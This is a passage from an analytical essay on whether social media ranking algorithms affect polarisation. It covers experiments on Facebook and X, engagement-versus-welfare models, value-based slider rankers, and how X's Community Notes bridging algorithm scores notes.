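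This is strong evidence that showing people fewer like-minded sources for three months does not reduce polarisation. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of hostile posts, because participants with the altered feed saw only 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of about 260 posts in total. Politics also made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, whereas about a third of posts were political in the sample of X users that Piccardi and colleagues studied.

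Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, reports that this didn't change political attitudes either.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook was changing its ranker while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. In separate data from Meta, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November and covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

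Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the newest-first feed. If its share of the newest-first feed is 100, its share of the ranked feed was 59.1. Reversing a 24% cut would raise that to 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8, which is still a share about 22% smaller than in the newest-first feed. On this estimate, the emergency measures could account for nearly half of the difference. The estimate is rough because it treats the cut as lasting throughout the experiment and because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

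Whether the measures made the ranked feed less hostile matters more for polarisation. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that covers 12 of the 63 measures. One of them cut a post's distribution by 60% if Facebook's software was 60% confident that the post was hate speech or incitement. Facebook dropped such measures in early December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

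If measures like this made the ranked feed milder, they would have made it more similar to the newest-first feed, and any effect on attitudes would have been harder to detect. This is less of a problem for the study of like-minded sources, because both of its groups had ranked feeds. Both groups may have seen less hostility than usual, but they still differed greatly in how much like-minded content they saw.

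The researchers who worked with Meta stand by their results. Jackson reports that they say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues quote the researchers acknowledging that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

The argument has since widened to Meta's influence on the research. In November 2025, team members González-Bailón and Lazer rejected the charge that they had let industry partners control how variables were coded (*Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*). Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that academics had relied on the platform's own classifiers, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

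Both sides have a point. Nyhan and colleagues say that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and that Meta could not block publication. But the researchers used an internal Facebook classifier to decide who was liberal or conservative, and outsiders still can't check when Facebook changed its ranker. Publishing the dates and effects of all 63 measures would do more to settle the dispute than further letters.

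### Switching X's ranker on and off

Tucker and Allen note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that experiments on real feeds generally need the platform's cooperation and rarely get it. Gauthier and colleagues ran one without it because X let its users choose between a ranked and a newest-first feed. In summer 2023 they recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for using that feed for about seven weeks and returning for a second survey.

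Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, about three-quarters had started on the ranked feed and the rest on the newest-first feed. This let the researchers compare people who switched the ranker on with people who stayed on the newest-first feed, and people who switched it off with people who kept it. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the subset who installed a browser extension, the recorded figure was 89%.

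The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching the ranker on. None of the effects of switching it off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Sharing Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
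| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Following a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching the ranker on made people's views more conservative. These results come from the 1,206 people who had started on the newest-first feed, so the confidence intervals are wide, and the true effect on policy priorities could be less than one point or nearly nine. (The priorities measure moves in steps of a third, so 4.7 points is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up a step.)

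Stronger evidence for a real effect comes from a single index that Gauthier and colleagues built from all the questions about policy and current events. The index rose by 0.12 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Affective polarisation barely changed when people switched the ranker on or off. A combined measure of affective polarisation and party loyalty changed by −0.004 SD when they switched it on and by 0.002 SD when they switched it off. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 SD for switching it on. This rules out an effect as large as the one on policy views, but not a reduction of 0.027 SD, which Stray and colleagues found with alternative rankers.

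### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Switching the ranker off is very unlikely to have fully reversed the effect of switching it on. A full reversal would have lowered the index of political views by about 0.12 SD, but the index rose by 0.017 SD, and the published figures imply a margin of error of less than 0.05 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help to explain this. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the newest-first feed, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the newest-first feed).

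Some people who switched the ranker on started following the conservative activists it showed them. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these people's newest-first feeds than in the feeds of those who had never switched. They would have kept seeing those accounts even if they had then turned the ranker off. The same would be true of people who had used the ranked feed for years, and the accounts they followed hardly changed when the experiment removed the ranker.

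This explanation is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to follow or unfollow accounts. The researchers also had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the newest-first feed. More people changed their view of the Trump investigations (an estimated 5.5 points) than began following a conservative account (3.7 points), so reading the ranked feed itself may also have mattered. A direct test would ask a random half of long-time users to unfollow the accounts they found through the ranker, then switch everyone to the newest-first feed.

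The two groups may also have responded differently because they contained different kinds of people. Someone who chooses a newest-first feed may care more about controlling what she sees, and may react more strongly when she loses that control. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics and got similar results, but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

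Other researchers generally praised the study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the findings complement the Meta results rather than contradict them. He thinks the ranker promoted engaging political posts that happened to be conservative at the time. If so, it could push opinion in a different direction in another country.

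### What the null results leave open

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, such as a newest-first feed. Judging by the 2020 results, someone who switches to a newest-first feed after years on a ranked one probably won't feel noticeably warmer towards the other party within three months.

They give us less evidence about what those earlier years did to her. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture the cumulative effects of using Facebook. They found no sign that the effect they measured depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against a large effect of past exposure. But if past exposure had most of its effect in the first few months, people who joined five and ten years ago would look much the same.

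An experiment on individuals can also miss effects that spread between them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier Facebook trial in which some users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

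Spillover can also hide an effect by changing the comparison group. Suppose a ranker makes its users 4 degrees colder towards the other party, and what they then write makes everyone in the network, including people without the ranker, 2 degrees colder. The experiment will show a difference of 4 degrees, even though removing the ranker for everyone would make its users 6 degrees warmer.

One remedy is to randomise groups of connected people. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how LinkedIn sorts users into clusters and gives everyone in a cluster the same version. Some spillover between clusters remains, and a study has far fewer clusters than people, so small effects are harder to detect.

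Simulations can cover a whole network, but they require more assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, October 2026) models what people see and whether they retweet it as separate steps. It fits the model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, then simulates moving everyone to a newest-first feed. In the simulation, people spread their retweets over a wider range of politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of those accounts overlapped more.

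The 2020 experiments couldn't have detected that kind of change. However, the model concerns who retweets whom, so it can't show whether people would like each other more. It also treats posts by politicians and news outlets as fixed, which leaves out any effect of ranking on what they write. Its simulated segregation correlated only moderately with the real figures (0.61).

The null results may also be because the outcomes measured change slowly. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and affective polarisation are too rigid to change much in a few weeks, unlike opinions on current events. This can't be the whole explanation, since Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation in about a week by moving hostile posts up or down people's X feeds. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once and may only slightly change how much hostility people see, so it is probably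 a poor test of hostility's effects.

### The case that rankers matter little

Sceptics think the public debate blames algorithms for choices that people make themselves. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of this view in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They argue that most people see little false or extremist content and that those who see a lot of it usually went looking for it.

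Much of their evidence comes from YouTube. In one study they cite, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. In another, 41% of views of far-right videos came from links on other websites, and 36% came directly after another video on YouTube. Researchers have also trained automated accounts on real people's viewing histories and let them follow YouTube's recommendations. These accounts watched less partisan content than the people did, which suggests that recommendations were more moderate than people's own choices.

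The sceptics also note that even giving up a platform can have little effect on how people feel about their opponents. Budak and colleagues cite experiments in which Americans who stopped using Facebook became less polarised on issues but showed no measurable change in affective polarisation. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stopped using Facebook had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups.

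Everyday hostility is a separate matter, and Budak and colleagues say their article doesn't cover harms such as polarisation caused by divisive content. They acknowledge that feedback loops make it hard to separate what people want from what a ranker has led them to want. For example, the viewing histories used to train the automated accounts partly resulted from earlier recommendations.

Their article appeared before Gauthier and colleagues published the results of the X experiment, the best evidence so far that an ordinary commercial ranker can change political opinions. However, switching the ranker on had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, which supports the sceptics on that point.

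### How to read an effect of one to three degrees

When researchers do find that a feed changes affective polarisation, the effect is usually a few degrees at most on the feeling thermometer. The table converts reductions of this size in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties into standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and into years of growth in the American gap, at 0.6 degrees a year.

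| Reduction in the gap | Equivalent years of growth | Effect in SD | Someone at the 50th percentile moves to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.7 | 0.05 | 48th | 6,300 |
| 2 degrees | 3.3 | 0.10 | 46th | 1,600 |
| 3 degrees | 5.0 | 0.15 | 44th | 700 |

The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If people's earlier ratings correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier ratings cuts this number by almost two-thirds. If the standard deviation is 30 degrees instead of 20, the effects measured in standard deviations shrink by a third and the number of people needed more than doubles.

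A reduction of 2 degrees is therefore too small to notice in any one person, but it would be substantial if it applied to a whole country and lasted. The comparison with years of growth only gives a sense of scale. It doesn't mean that rankers caused that growth or that a new ranker would undo it.

Before relying on such a figure, a reader should check its margin of error, since an estimate of 2 degrees with a margin of 1.8 is compatible with almost no effect. The reader should also check whether the figure refers to the gap or only to the rating of the other party.

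The same average can also come from very different responses. A 2-degree reduction could mean that the gap narrowed by 2 degrees for everyone, or by 20 degrees for one person in ten and not at all for the rest. Many experiments measure attitudes while the altered feed is still running, so researchers would need to survey people again some weeks after they return to their usual feed to find out whether the effect lasts.

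## Ranking posts by what people say they value

If a feed makes its readers unhappy or sets them against each other, its designers can change the objective, for example by giving less weight to people's immediate reactions and more to what they say they value. The audits of Twitter and X offer some support for this approach. Users wanted the political tweets Twitter chose for them less than those in a newest-first feed, and X tended to promote posts expressing values that its users cared less about.

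### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten all the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

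Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Each post has probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user automatically keeps scrolling. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average. Viewing any post means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

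A session therefore has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, the user gains v − W from each post. In the second, she has had enough but can't leave until a post fails to appeal to her impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and she loses W on each.

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her expected welfare is negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she enjoys ten posts and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its posts harder to put down, or if it makes them interesting for longer.

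| Feed | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No impulsive scrolling (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Harder still (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Hardest (p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q ≈ 0.93) | 14 | 7 |

She stays for 14 posts on two of these feeds, but her welfare is 1 on one and 7 on the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p, engagement grows until her welfare reaches zero, and then she abruptly quits.

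Posts that are hard to put down can also be worth more to the reflective self. Suppose v rises from 1.5 by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. Her welfare then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and she views 11 posts. Session length peaks at about 19 posts, when p is about 0.9 and her welfare has fallen back to zero. Some of the extra engagement is good for her, but the platform could not tell from the session data where her welfare peaks.

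The model shows what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the right ones, although someone may be glad to have read an article she would never have planned to read. And because the model includes only one person, it can't show whether a feed that satisfies her reflective self would improve her relations with other people.

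### Asking people about individual posts

Few companies would stop ranking by engagement altogether. In 2022, users whom Twitter had kept on a newest-first feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to a study cited by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Their paper draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts as a ranking signal alongside engagement.

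A platform might ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time. It trains a model on the answers, predicts what everyone else would have said, and adds the prediction to the score:

score = Σ (weight × probability of a reaction) + weight × predicted answer

A random sample includes people who never reply to anything, so a small group of habitual arguers can't dominate it as they can dominate replies. But the data are sparse, because a platform can interrupt people only so often. One company at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If half of all posts are worth a user's time and the model recommends half of all posts, that correlation means about 60% of the posts it recommends would be worthwhile, compared with 40% of the rest. Such predictions are a poor guide to any one post, but they could still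 improve a feed of several hundred.

The same model may also work well on posts about cats and badly on posts about politics, so a platform worried about hostility may have to collect extra answers about political posts. The wording of a question can also change the answers. People at the workshop had often found that users gave significantly different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger other people. Users also tend to give fours and fives on five-point scales, which may be why YouTube once used a scale with "not good" at the bottom and four grades of praise above it, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

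Facebook tested a "worth your time" prediction on political posts for 15 days in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several companies said at least one of their survey models correlated with whether users stayed in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Negative feedback can help too, even though it is rare. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as much as positive ones. It trained a model on signals such as clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions to help rank posts. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and users' ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. These results are encouraging for efforts to reduce hostility, though neither figure measures how people felt about their opponents.

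Platforms also ask people how satisfied they are overall, but the answers hardly change when the ranking does. After Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and users who had kept the old one for six months. An engineer choosing between two sets of ranking weights would therefore learn very little from such a measure.

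### Watching whether people come back

A platform can track whether people return instead of asking them what they value. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite when it stopped using some measures of quality to rank content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which in both cases would have been too soon to see the long-term effect.

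Researchers at Meta have tried to build this distinction into the ranker itself. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) model the timing of people's visits to separate what is useful to them from what merely engages them. ("System 2" is a psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking.) They reason that a gripping argument may bring someone back that evening, but something she found useful should still make her more likely to return weeks later.

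This approach needs no surveys, and every user supplies data. But the data take weeks to arrive, and it is hard to tell which posts led a user to return. Someone who views 94 posts a day, the median in the sample of X users that Piccardi and colleagues studied, sees more than 650 in a week. Her return the following Monday is almost no evidence about any one of them, so the model has to find faint patterns across a very large number of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies struggle even to estimate which weights on ordinary reactions would maximise retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and patterns in existing data may only reflect differences between users.

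Returning is still a behaviour, and people return out of habit. In the two-selves model, the user opens the app whenever her expected welfare from it is above zero, so she would return as reliably for a welfare of 1 as for 7. Real people probably visit more often if they get more out of the app, but a ranker rewarded for return visits could also learn to change their tastes, as in the earlier example of sensational news.

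### Requests in plain language and sliders

A user can also state her preferences before seeing any posts. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) presents a method for controlling a recommender with requests in ordinary language. A request can include conditions, such as asking for posts about public safety only if they also show concern for the people affected. But users have to write these requests, and Cunningham and colleagues doubted that many would, because few use even much simpler controls. The platform also has to work out how well each candidate post fits each user's request, which could take a lot of computation if a large language model did it afresh every time.

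Sliders are less expressive but cheaper to run. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a ranker that scores each post once on Schwartz's 19 values and can then reuse those scores for every user. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the post's text, images and links, together with definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. It returns a score from 0 to 6 for each value.
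2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). Values she leaves alone have a weight of 0.
3. The ranker multiplies each of the post's scores by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals. Tied posts stay in the order that X's own ranker gave them.

Here is an invented example with two users and three posts. Ana gives nature a weight of 1, caring 0.5 and wealth −1. Ben gives them −1, −0.5 and 1. The first post shows volunteers replanting a burnt forest, the second argues politely that a new mine would pay for a better hospital, and the third calls conservationists parasites who live off honest miners.

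| Post | Nature | Caring | Wealth | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanting the forest | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 + 1.5 − 0 = 6.5 | −6.5 |
| Polite case for the mine | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 + 1 − 5 = −4 | 4 |
| "Parasites" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

Ben sees the polite argument for the mine first, then the insult, then the post about the forest. Ana sees the same posts in reverse order. The insult ranks above the polite argument in her feed because the argument expresses concern for wealth more strongly, and she asked to see less of that.

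The insult also isn't penalised for its contempt for conservation. GPT-4o gives a post 0 for a value whether the post contradicts the value or has nothing to do with it, so the insult gets the same score for nature as an unrelated post. If a user asks for more tolerance, tolerant posts will rise, but intolerant posts will fall no further than neutral ones. To reduce hostility, a designer would have to allow negative scores or measure hostility separately.

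### Whether users recognised their feeds

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a single value. In March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts from their own account, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly. They picked the feed with more content reflecting that value, and did this four times with a different value each time.

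Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. About 37% got all four right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Some values were much easier to spot than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but those ranked by independent action only 62% of the time. They did no better than chance at recognising feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others, though only 17 people saw such a feed.

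In July 2025 another 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could adjust between one and five sliders or all 19. Those who changed one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Changing still more made little difference. To check that people weren't simply recognising X's usual order, the researchers compared some of the value-ranked feeds with randomly shuffled ones and got similar results.

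This shows that the labels and sorting work well enough for users to recognise the resulting feed, but not that they prefer it. Each person used the system in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would keep using it or whether doing so would change their attitudes.

The order of posts differed greatly from X's. For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the average rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's τ, which compares posts two at a time) was only 0.06, so about 53 in every 100 pairs of posts kept their relative order. The researchers conclude that current rankers don't reflect the values users want to see. I think that goes too far, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a τ of about 0.

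The new feeds contained more posts expressing each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values than X's feeds did. The increase was largest for the group that includes caring and equality (4.5 points, on a scale where the largest possible increase was 42.4) and for openness to change (3.8). It was only about 1.3 each for the group that includes tradition and security and the group that includes achievement and power. So these users mostly asked for more concern for others and more independence and novelty. Posts in the new feeds also expressed values more strongly overall, probably because they replaced posts that express hardly any, and some people may find that tiring.

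The choice between sliders and a questionnaire also matters. Nearly everyone's slider settings agreed to some extent with the values they reported in the questionnaire, but the average correlation was only 0.39. Someone can care deeply about tradition without wanting to read posts about it.

### Value echo chambers

Ranking by stated values may resolve a person's inner conflict but still push groups further apart. Ana no longer has to fight her own impulses, but she and Ben now read opposite feeds. Ziv Epstein worked on both the value-based ranker and the audit of X. When 404 Media asked him about this problem, he agreed that people might see only content aligned with their values, and called this "a very scary and dark reality".

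He replied that choosing values in advance makes people stop and think about what they care about, instead of reacting to whatever is on the screen. He speculated that many of them do want to see a diverse range of content and talk to people on the other side, though he said he didn't "have the data for this".

Evidence from other studies is mixed. The young adults in the study of news feeds said that an ideal feed should balance perspectives. But when Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the tweets people said they wanted, the new feed mainly removed attacks on their own side. Even someone who sincerely wants variety would have trouble asking for it with these sliders, because this ranker, like X's, scores each post separately.

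Ranking by values also doesn't have to divide people by party. A Republican and a Democrat who both love forests might both enjoy the post about replanting one. In an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, Epstein and two colleagues suggest using this overlap to show people posts that cross political lines but also appeal to something they value. They think this could lead people out of echo chambers better than just confronting them with the other side.

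Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also propose limiting how far anyone can push a value up or down. Suppose posts expressing tradition make up between 5% and 20% of the feed for most users. With the limit, someone who set tradition to −1 would still see it in 5% of her posts. This would keep her in some contact with opposing values, but it wouldn't ensure that those posts were polite.

It is unclear how much harm the separation would do. When Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of like-minded sources in people's Facebook feeds by about a third for three months, affective polarisation didn't measurably change. That makes me less worried about a moderate increase in like-minded posts, although the experiment didn't test one. A feed built entirely from someone's own priorities could also be far more uniform than Facebook's was.

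### How many people want controls, and how many use them

In 2026, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. The share among adults under 30 had risen from 38% in March 2023.

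A preference for chronological feeds doesn't show how many people want value sliders. The polls suggest that many Americans are unhappy with engagement ranking, or at least say they are. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less with them. This is probably true, but it doesn't settle what people want. In the two-selves model, a user would also scroll less if the platform removed posts she found hard to resist, and she would be better off.

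Far fewer people act on these preferences. Most companies at the 2024 paper's workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

People tend to keep whatever settings they are given, so low use of a control doesn't necessarily mean low demand for it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when it was visible by default, but 35% left it hidden when it was hidden by default. Making a control easier to find also helps, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold this way.

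Default weights could spare people the work of setting 19 sliders, but someone at the company would have to choose those weights, and they would no longer express what each user values. Optional sliders avoid that problem, but the heaviest users seem least likely to want their feeds to change. Those users also supply many of the reactions a ranker learns from, so even if everyone else adjusted their feeds, the engagement predictions behind those feeds might change very little.

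## Ranking posts by approval across opposed groups

A feed built from each user's stated values could leave Ana and Ben reading opposite posts. Another kind of ranker looks for posts that both would approve of. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe the goal of bridging as more understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. A ranker can't observe trust, so it needs a proxy. Ovadya and Thorburn find "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who usually disagree, the most promising proxy. In practice, "bridging" mostly means ranking content higher when it gets this kind of approval.

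Diverse approval differs from popularity, because a post can win a majority by pleasing one large group. People can also approve of a post without agreeing with it. Ben may want the mine and still approve of a post against it because the post explains his opponents' worries fairly.

Showing Ben more posts by conservationists would be easier than bridging, but it can backfire. In an experiment that Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018, Republicans and Democrats on Twitter were paid to follow an automated account that reposted the other side's politicians and commentators. After a month the Republicans had become more conservative, while the Democrats' views hadn't changed significantly. The experiment measured political views, so it is only indirect evidence about hostility. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues raised the other side's share of the feed and had no measurable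 effect on affective polarisation. A random selection of the other side's posts includes its attacks as well as its arguments, whereas a bridging ranker is designed to select the posts that Ben's own side has received well.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. It selects short notes to show on posts and doesn't order the feed. Volunteers write the notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

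The algorithm predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A rater's leniency is how readily they call notes helpful. The system works out the positions of raters and notes on a single line from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's party. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

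The system chooses all these numbers to make its predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. The helpfulness term is the support a note has left after accounting for raters' leniency and side-taking, and it largely determines whether X shows the note.

In an invented example, the overall mean and everyone's leniency are zero, and every rater is at either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 approves of note A and nobody at −1 does, so its helpfulness plus its position equals 1, and its helpfulness minus its position equals 0. Its helpfulness and position are therefore both 0.5. On each side, 70% of raters approve of note B, so its helpfulness is 0.7 and its position is 0.

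| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from raters at +1 | 100% | 70% |
| Approval from raters at −1 | 0% | 70% |
| Plain average if 80% of raters are at +1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Helpfulness in the model | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A plain average ranks A first because more of its supporters rated the posts. The model ranks B first, and another thousand raters from A's side wouldn't change that.

### The penalty and the thresholds

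X also uses regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps the model from reading too much into a few ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position, so the model tends to put a note's support down to side-taking before it credits the note itself. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero:

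helpfulness ≈ average × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the average is taken after subtracting the other terms from each rating. Note B would score 0.37 after ten ratings and 0.61 after sixty.

To pass, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40, a threshold that dates from *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm. A note scoring −0.08 or less is marked as not helpful, and anything in between "needs more ratings". X also requires a position between −0.5 and 0.5 and applies some other checks. Note B would pass after about 12 ratings. Note A's helpfulness of 0.5 is high enough, so only the position limit excludes it, but this is partly because the example sets the overall mean to zero. If the mean were 0.2, A's helpfulness would be 0.3 and B's would be 0.5, so only B would meet the helpfulness threshold.

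As a side effect of the penalty, a mildly favourable rating can get a note hidden. A note with 18 ratings and an average of 0.6 scores 10.8 / 27 = 0.40, just enough to appear. One more rating of 0.3 lowers the score to 11.1 / 28, or about 0.396, and the note disappears.

The penalty also holds back notes that have good ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte found that a third of about 530,000 notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold had a high enough average. Most of these will probably never appear, because 69% of those old enough to check received no further ratings that counted after the first three days. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already published, and the opposition to it is no stronger. In a replay of X's data on 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 publications. Notes published under both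 rules appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under Laprevotte's. A sample of raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's rule had published.

### How many notes appear, and how late

X publishes around one in ten Community Notes. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) put the share at 10% and falling in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, and Laprevotte gives 9%. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that the share varied widely by subject. X had published 27% of the notes about scams, 9% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, and only 6% to 7% of those about immigration, elections, and Israel and Gaza.

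Meta built its own version of Community Notes from X's published algorithm when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States. In September 2025 it had 15,000 notes and had published 6% of them, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. A year later it claimed 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, counts all 50,000 as published, which would be one for every 28 contributors.

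Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found that 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's US bureau since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts it had checked on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did, and that its notes are newer than X's. The low share on Instagram and the higher daily total could both be true if Meta's volunteers mostly write about things that AFP doesn't check.

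Notes also arrive late. According to Laprevotte, they appear on X an average of 26 hours after the post. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that it took a median of 10.4 hours for someone to write a note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. It also found that raters never reached a verdict on 88% of the notes.

The delay greatly limits how much good a note can do. Estimates of how much a note reduces further reposting range from 45% to 62%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found a reduction of 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. But earlier research that Laprevotte cites found that notes usually became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a post would have had 1,000 reposts, and a note that halves further reposting arrives after 800, the post still gets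 900, only 10% fewer.

This may help explain two results that look contradictory. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one group of researchers first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts, but found no effect on engagement with misinformation in a later analysis. X doesn't attach notes at random, so all these estimates depend on finding comparable posts without notes.

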